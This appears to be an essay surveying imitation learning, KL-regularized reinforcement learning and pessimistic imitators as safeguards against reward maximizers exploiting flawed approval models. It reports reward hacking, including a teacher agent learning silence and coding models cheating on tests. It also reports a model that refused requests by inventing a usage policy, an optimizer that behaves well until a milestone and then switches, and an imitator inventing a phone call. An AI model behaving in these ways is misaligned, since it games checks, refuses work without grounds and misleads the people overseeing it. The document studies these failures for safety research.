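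### Copying a symptom instead of a cause

An imitator can also go wrong because it has learned the wrong reason for what the human does. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings of human driving, the light predicts braking very well, since a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. An imitator can therefore learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, it then never starts to brake, because the light only comes on once the car is braking. If the engineers cover the dashboard during training and driving, the imitator drives better despite having less information, because it has to learn to brake for what is in front of the car, such as a pedestrian.

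The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Wang and colleagues that de Haan and colleagues discuss. Two imitators with the same architecture learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One of them also received the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting held-out human driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
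| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The imitator that predicted human driving better drove worse, with about twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but the distances and interventions also showed that it drove worse. Similarly, when De Haan and colleagues printed the player's previous action in a corner of the screen in the game Pong, the imitator became better at predicting held-out demonstrations but worse at playing.

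This resembles the problem developers face with accuracy tests for approval models. A test on human data can favor the worse system, because the misleading clue works perfectly as long as a human produces the data. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats repetition of the previous action as a widespread form of the problem. An email assistant could easily develop this habit. The tone of one email predicts the tone of the next, mostly because the state of the negotiation influences both. An assistant that learned to match the tone of its own last email would stay curt for weeks after a single curt reply.

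De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a policy that can ignore any combination of its inputs, then test which combinations work. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial episodes were enough to find the real causes. The candidate causes for an email are harder to list, and each trial would involve a real supplier.

### Reading one's own words as evidence

People often act on information that isn't in the record. An imitator trained on that record learns that their actions reveal something about the world, which is true as long as a person is acting.

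*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An imitator that sees only the expert's choices and their results learns to open each box half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. It picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it has won, although its chance is still 50%.

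Over many rounds, the imitator can get stuck. Ortega and colleagues' experiment uses five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator doesn't know which is best, and in each round it samples from its prediction of what the expert would do next.

This fails because playing a machine makes the imitator more confident that the machine is the best, even after a loss. Suppose the imitator gives machine 3 a 20% chance of being the best, then plays it and loses. The loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is a bad machine, so the estimate should fall to 8%. But the imitator counts its own play as if the expert had made it, and the expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. Combining the two doubles the odds in favor of machine 3, and the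 estimate rises to 33%.

Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds in which the imitator treated its own choices as evidence. It found the best machine in one run and settled mostly on bad machines in the other two. In another three runs, it learned only from the payouts, and it moved towards the best machine every time. Six runs only illustrate the effect, but the mechanism follows from the arithmetic.

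In the email example, the overseer writes "as we agreed on the phone" only when there has been a call. The assistant has no record of calls, so it uses the phrase about as often as he does. Once the phrase is in the correspondence, the assistant treats it as evidence that there was a call, and may then state what was agreed. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a similar failure in an imitator of a stock trader who had private information. The trader's purchases were nearly always profitable, so the imitator predicts a profit from whatever it buys.

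Neither more demonstrations of the same kind nor a larger model removes this error, because the imitator has predicted the record correctly. The effect is small when the record shows what the person knew, as it would if every phone call left a note in the file. Otherwise, the imitator has to learn the difference between its own actions and the expert's. Ortega and colleagues teach it this difference by having the expert say what he would have done at each point in an episode that the imitator is controlling. They regard learning it from recorded demonstrations alone as an open problem.

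### Software agents trained on demonstrations

Covariate shift, the gap between the situations in training and those in use, affects language-model agents as well as kart racing. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained models to imitate a stronger language model at fixing bugs in real software, which can take as many as 80 rounds of reading files, running commands and editing code. They found that the situations the student and the expert got into grew further apart as a task went on.

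They then let the student begin each task and handed control to the expert at a random point within the first 30 rounds. In one case, the student spent 29 rounds failing to find the bug before the expert took over, then found and fixed it. They kept the attempts that passed the software's tests and trained the student only on the expert's part of each attempt. Compared with training on the expert's complete demonstrations, this raised the share of bugs fixed by a relative 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion.

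These gains are modest. Lauffer and colleagues' new model scored 40.0%. In their evaluation, a rival 32-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations scored 36.4%, but its developers measured 40.2% in their own. A different testing set-up can therefore change a score by as much as the improvement.

In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had the student control some rounds of each task and the expert control the others, and recorded what the expert would have done in every round. Their 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fixed 27.3% and 29.8% of the bugs in a standard test, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative they tried. That alternative was also better than training on demonstrations alone.

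Both studies used language models as the experts and much smaller models as the students, so the students probably couldn't have matched the experts exactly. A large model that imitates people might drift less. The studies also measured how many bugs the agents fixed, and an agent that fails to fix a bug hasn't necessarily done anything dangerous. In Lauffer and colleagues' work, the student commonly failed by repeatedly reading a file piece by piece until it ran out of time. Few human programmers would do that, but the harm is mostly wasted electricity.

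### Asking the demonstrator what to do next

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced with their kart and Mario experiments. It works as follows:

1. Train an imitator on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what he would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the imitator on everything, and repeat.

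The imitator may still steer towards the edge of the track, but the training data now include what a human does there. After fifteen rounds of about 1,000 examples each, the kart never fell off. In the Mario game, the imitator got stuck against obstacles, was shown the correct action, and learned to get away from them.

In theory, DAgger limits the extra loss to roughly uTε plus a constant, so the loss grows linearly with the length of the task instead of with its square. This helps only if the expert can recover from mistakes. DAgger can teach a car to steer away from a cliff, but a human's advice is of little use after the car has driven off it. When one mistake can ruin the whole task in this way, u is as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of the task's length.

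Foster and colleagues' results suggest that the labels are less valuable than researchers used to think, provided the learner can represent the expert exactly. They also describe a two-step task in which labels help enormously. The expert's first action is very hard to predict, but a wrong first action is easy to correct in the second step. An imitator that learns only from demonstrations has to master the first step, while one that also has labels can get it wrong and learn the correction from a handful of episodes.

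DAgger can take a lot of the expert's time. The Mario experiment used 5,000 labeled examples in each of twenty rounds, or 100,000 in all, which was practical because the expert was a program. If the email assistant handled 1,000 correspondences of 50 messages each, the overseer would have to write 50,000 replies to emails that had already been answered. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers to solve one simple control task and tens of thousands to solve another. Christiano's random reviews use the same idea but need far fewer labels. An imitator can also save labels by asking for help only when its predictions disagree.

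A second problem is that the imitator needs somewhere to make its mistakes safely. A kart can fall off a virtual track as often as necessary, but an engineer can't put a human driver in front of a truck to see how he would swerve. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, that a failed attempt can damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue its plan, and that human supervision and resets are expensive. To learn how to deal with confused suppliers, the email assistant has to encounter real ones, unless the developer can simulate them.

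### Errors that nobody selected

An imitator that has gone off course and an approval maximizer that has found an adversarial action are both doing something no human would do, but only the maximizer chose its action because the approval model rated it highly.

The difference is largest for harm that takes planning. Suppose a fraud requires ten unusual steps in the right order. A maximizer that overrates the finished plan carries it out. If an imitator that has strayed from human behavior has a one in 1,000 chance of taking each step, and the steps are independent, it completes the fraud once in 10³⁰ attempts. The true chance is higher, because one mistake makes the next more likely. Still, the imitators in these experiments got stuck, went around in circles or fell off the track, and none drifted into a competent plan.

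An imitator's mistakes should also be easier to catch, because imitation, unlike search, doesn't favor mistakes that the approval model misses. Random text scored very low on a reward model, so an approval model that is useless as a target for search may still work well as a filter for an imitator's mistakes.

This advantage is smaller for mistakes that look like good work. An imitator of business emails writes fluently and confidently whether or not its facts are right, so an invented phone call may convince the overseer as easily as the invented contract clause did. The imitator learned this style from people who wanted to persuade, even though it didn't select the claim for its persuasiveness.

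A mistake could also lead the imitator to imitate a different human. If it writes a threatening sentence by accident and then treats that sentence as evidence about who is writing, the most likely next sentence is one by somebody who makes threats. The behavior that followed might be purposeful even though the original mistake was undirected. The damage would be limited to things that some person might do, which is a much weaker assurance than limiting it to what the overseer would do. None of the experiments here tests this possibility.

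In some tasks, undirected errors are worse. A car has to stay within a narrow strip of road, and almost any persistent steering error will take it out. If a car is one centimeter off center and the error grows by 10% each second, it will be 90 centimeters off after about 47 seconds. That is enough to cross the line in a typical lane, and it happens without any search for mistakes. An imitator that makes ten steering decisions a second, with a one in a million chance of an unrecoverable error at each, will crash about once every 28 hours. The driving imitators in Grand Theft Auto collided even though they weren't rewarded for it.

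An approval maximizer might well drive better than an imitator. Suppose it chooses among ten steering angles by predicting how a human would rate the car's position a second later. A person who would never let a car drift to the edge of its lane can still rate that position poorly, so ratings can cover situations that demonstrations leave out. The maximizer would then steer back towards the center from anywhere in the lane. Its approval model could also be wrong near the edge, but a search over only ten angles has few errors to find. If the same maximizer also controlled the passengers' screens, it could look for a message that persuades them to rate a bad drive highly.

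## What a maximizer can do with an imitator's uncertainty

When an imitator acts alone, nothing pushes it to favor its own mistakes. But developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, and subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from the original imitator. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, they use the penalty because a model that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

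If an imitator gave zero probability to every action its overseer would never take, the penalty for diverging from the imitator would rule those actions out too, because any policy that might take one would have infinite divergence. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that language models usually give every token some probability, although the probability of a whole text can be extremely small.

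Some developers now omit the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. But *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence that a carefully designed penalty improves both reasoning and training stability.

### The price of a rare action

Suppose the email assistant's overseer never threatens suppliers, but the imitator gives a threat a probability of 0.001. A policy that always threatens has a divergence of log(1/0.001), or 6.9 nats, from the imitator. More generally, raising an action's probability from q to α, and leaving the proportions among the other actions unchanged, costs

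α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q))

| Share of emails with a threat | KL divergence from the imitator |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 nats |
| 1% | 0.014 nats |
| 10% | 0.37 nats |
| 50% | 2.8 nats |
| 100% | 6.9 nats |

The number of nats needed to make an action certain grows slowly as the action gets rarer. If the threat were ten times as rare, making it certain would take only 2.3 more nats, and even a one-in-a-billion action would take 20.7 nats.

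A high enough rating can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the approval model wrongly rates the threat 10 and still rates the three ordinary replies 2, 3 and 1. The ideal policy under the penalty multiplies the imitator's probability for each reply by e^(rating/β), so with β = 1 it threatens the supplier in 67% of emails. If the imitator had given the threat a probability of one in a million, the figure would be 0.2%. With a probability of zero, the policy would never make the threat.

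The penalty therefore gives some protection, but how much depends on the exact probabilities the imitator assigns to actions no human took, and the demonstrations provide the least evidence about those probabilities.

### Close to the imitator but far from the human

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues' paper on this problem, starts with a small example. The human never threatens anyone, the imitator threatens someone in 0.1% of emails, and the trained assistant behaves exactly like the imitator. The human's divergence from the imitator is 0.001 nats and the assistant's is zero, but the assistant's divergence from the human is infinite.

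Ordinary distances can't behave like this because they satisfy the triangle inequality. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, for example, they are within two miles of each other. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so keeping an assistant close to the imitator doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the human.

Total variation distance does obey the triangle inequality, but it makes a worse constraint. The same paper proves that if an optimizer may move a fixed total variation distance from its base policy, it raises the probability of only the actions with the highest expected reward. This holds even if the base policy is the human himself. With a limit of 1%, an assistant whose approval model rated threats highest would threaten in 1% of emails. The same bound is reassuring for an imitator, which isn't driven to concentrate its errors on one action, but a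 maximizer would use all of it on the most overrated action.

### A theorem about new situations

An imitator with enough data might assign a negligible probability to threats in ordinary correspondence, but Cohen and colleagues' main theorem is about situations unlike any in the data.

It uses an idealized imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data. Each explanation starts with a weight of 2^−n, where n is the length in bits of the program that computes it, so simpler explanations get more weight. No computer can run this exactly, but it is a standard mathematical model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

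Now take an event that has never happened and that a short program can recognize, such as the arrival of the assistant's millionth email. The proof runs as follows:

1. For every program that predicts the overseer, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until the millionth email and then predicts whatever actions earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The data can't count against the longer program, because the two have agreed about everything so far.
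3. If the longer program needs Δ extra bits, it therefore keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the shorter one.
4. After the millionth email, the imitator gives the reward-seeking behavior at least that much probability, so an optimizer can adopt it for at most Δ log 2 nats.

With Δ = 30, the imitator gives the switch a probability of about one in a billion, and the optimizer pays at most 20.8 nats. This covers everything it does afterwards, whether that is a hundred actions or a million. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound that is also true.)

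More data helps very little. As the assistant gains experience, the simplest event it hasn't yet seen takes longer to describe, which increases the KL divergence needed to switch. But huge round numbers have short descriptions, so there is always a fairly simple milestone ahead. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An optimizer could also imitate the overseer faithfully until the milestone and use its whole KL budget then.

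The theorem proves that some reward-seeking policies incur only a small penalty for departing from the imitator. Concluding that they are dangerous requires a further assumption, that policies with nearly maximal reward are harmful. The size of Δ is also uncertain. It includes the length of programs for recognizing the event and computing the reward, which may be short, and the length of a number that depends on the whole history so far, which is harder to estimate. A neural network also may not weigh explanations the way Solomonoff induction does, so the theorem is a reason to test real imitators but doesn't predict how they will behave.

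### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues' experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and an agent built on top of Mixtral's predictions wrote the teacher's. A small classifier scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

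The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, measured from ordinary Mixtral. The researchers had tried the usual constant KL penalty, but it no longer constrained the agent once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty replies use very few tokens, so the agent could collect this reward many times. It even switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't bring about silence every time, but it still used almost its entire budget to make silence more likely.

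As in the theorem, the agent departs from the model's predictions mainly at the start. After a few empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them, so staying silent adds almost no further departure. This also doesn't require the heavy-tailed ratings in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, since no reply could earn more than 1.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
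|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The researchers also argue that the agent had moved further from people than from the imitator. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." That seems right, but it's a guess about the training data.

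GPT-3.5-turbo is a weak judge by current standards, but even a weak judge can prefer a conversation to silence. Mixtral was close to the state of the art at the time and is now far behind. There were only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent hadn't learned to earn much reward. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the theorem directly. In the theorem, the harmful behavior is simple because "maximize the reward" has a short description, while silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment does confirm that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern that its human sources would rarely follow, with only a small KL divergence from the imitator.

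### Why the total matters more than the average

Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers think about the total divergence rather than the amount per token. A budget of 20 nats sounds tight when averaged over a 256-token transcript, at less than 0.08 nats per token. They retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the average. The share of empty replies from the teacher stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation took place after the switch.

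Some training programs do the opposite. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which trains a language model to work with catalytic materials, divides its KL estimate by the length of the text. A rule like this weakens the deterrent as replies get longer. A switch that adds 6.9 nats to the estimate before division counts as 0.069 in a 100-token reply and 0.0069 in a 1,000-token reply.

Misbehavior incurs a larger KL penalty when the imitator assigns it low probability at every step. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves, for one training method, that a model which departs from its reference on a constant fraction of its reasoning steps incurs a penalty that grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Gibberish can incur a large penalty for the same reason. Kwa and colleagues used automated search to find token sequences, and making the best one certain would have required a KL divergence of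 about 1,340 nats, compared with at most 20 for the teacher's silence. A KL penalty is therefore a strong defence against text that stays improbable under the imitator, but a weak one against a pattern that the imitator is likely to continue.

Small changes in behavior can also have large consequences outside the text. In a simulation where an agent helps control patients' glucose levels, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found that policies with similar action probabilities produced vastly different glucose levels. Penalizing differences in the situations the agent reached worked better than penalizing differences in its actions. Replacing KL with χ² divergence often helped too. If an action is ten times as rare, the penalty for making it certain is about ten times as large under χ², but only 2.3 nats larger under KL. Neither change corrects an imitator that gives too much probability to something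 a human would never do.

### Evidence from newer models

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of a judge that reasons before it answers. The model learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. On a standard creative writing test, with the test's usual judge, GPT-4.1, the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Like silence, this formula fits almost any conversation, so it looks as if it would incur only a small KL penalty. But Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty by default, because they hadn't found that one improved performance, so the result doesn't show how large the penalty would have been.

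A penalty can also make a model keep the imitator's faults. In one setting tested in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a stronger penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it pulled the model back towards the base model's mix of honest and dishonest ways to earn the reward. In this case, training without the penalty would have reached a better mix.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging evidence in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They used a KL penalty to preserve a model's persona, the character it adopts in response to a given prompt, while training it with reinforcement learning. The share of answers that exploited the reward fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. So a well-targeted penalty can stop the exploits that arise in today's training. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about an optimizer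 capable enough to find any exploit the penalty still allows.

### An imitator that doesn't guess

Trying to fix this by making the imitator more confident can destabilize training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) found that the KL term explodes as an imitator's predictions become too narrow, even if they are accurate on average.

Cohen and colleagues instead propose measuring divergence from a pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when its models of the human disagree. They introduced this kind of imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

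Suppose one plausible model of the overseer assigns zero probability to his threatening a supplier, and another assigns 1%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights both models equally gives a threat a probability of 0.5%. An optimizer with a limit on its KL divergence from this imitator can make the threat certain if the limit is at least 5.3 nats. The pessimistic imitator uses the lowest estimate, zero, so no finite limit is high enough.

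This leads to a much stronger guarantee. Write π for the optimizer's policy, ν for the pessimistic imitator and μ for the human. If the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, ν(a) is never greater than μ(a), so

log(π(a)/ν(a)) ≥ log(π(a)/μ(a))

for every action. Averaging over the optimizer's actions gives KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ μ). Any policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the human, and it can't do anything the human would never do. It can still make the human's own rare mistakes more common, for the same price as any other rare action.

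The pessimistic imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than 1, which limits how closely a policy that always acts can match it. If they add up to 0.89, the closest such policy has a divergence of 0.12 nats, and if the plausible models agree on nothing, every such policy has an infinite divergence. The optimizer must therefore be allowed to stop and ask. The existing proof guarantees that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite sum, but this still permits requests to go on forever. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the guarantee and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

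Nobody had a practical version of this method when Cohen and colleagues proposed it. A computer can't keep track of every plausible explanation of a person's behavior, and they didn't know how to approximate the method for a large language model. Training several imitators and using the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action would be a step toward an approximation. But the imitators might all share the same mistake, and the researchers were reluctant to endorse this approach where a catastrophe is possible.

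*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can be run in practice. It combines several models and either produces an output or abstains. Its risk is competitive with that of the safest models in the group, provided the safe models' outputs overlap enough. The experiments used synthetic distributions and image generation, so they don't show how the method would hold up under an optimizer trained on rewards.

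*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model cautious instead. Training with an ordinary reward model worked much better with a KL penalty than without one, but training with the pessimistic reward model worked better without the penalty. This is good news for approval maximization, although it shows only that the reward model withstood the optimization in those tests.

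Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the imitator and let a trusted mentor take over in new situations. Their agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1 but considers it possible that they could fall to −L. If it gives a probability p to a permanent disaster of this kind, its expected reward is at most

1 − (L + 1)p

and the mentor takes over when the expected reward falls to −1. With L = 999, a disaster probability of 0.2% is enough. In an unprecedented situation the agent can't rule out disaster, so it tends to hand over control at exactly the point where the earlier theorem allows an optimizer to switch. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with a large enough L, the agent's own optimizing never causes a given simple event until a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the L required.

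This agent isn't computable either, and its designers haven't tested an approximation. It can't tell good surprises from bad ones, so it would also avoid beneficial actions that its mentor had never taken. It might build a successor without the same restraint, and the mentor might be unable to stop that successor.

The same trade-off came up in an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, where one reader objected that keeping an AI close to human behavior works only until somebody wants it to do what a human couldn't. Another replied that if we can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, we can probably also extrapolate what normal behavior would be there. Extrapolating from rewards does seem to reach further in some cases. We can recognize a cure for malaria as a success even if we would never have thought of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues accept that their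 approach could limit superhuman performance, and aim for an AI that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic.

### Sampling and searching

An imitator can be fairly safe to sample from but unsafe to optimize against, as in the earlier example of one bad action in 10,000. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a measured example. Qwen3-8B, a language model that had learned from demonstrations, cheated on 3% of programming problems. After reinforcement learning on a different task, it cheated on 17%. Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, cheated on 4% before either kind of training and 41% after both. The demonstrations may have taught some of the cheating, so these figures don't isolate the effect of optimization, but for Qwen3-8B most of the increase came with the reinforcement learning.

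The risk of sampling from an imitator depends on the total probability it assigns to harmful actions and on how harmful they are. A maximizer's risk depends instead on the most overrated action it can find, which may be far too rare to appear in any sample the developer could feasibly check. An imitator's guesses about unfamiliar situations therefore matter most when a maximizer searches through them.
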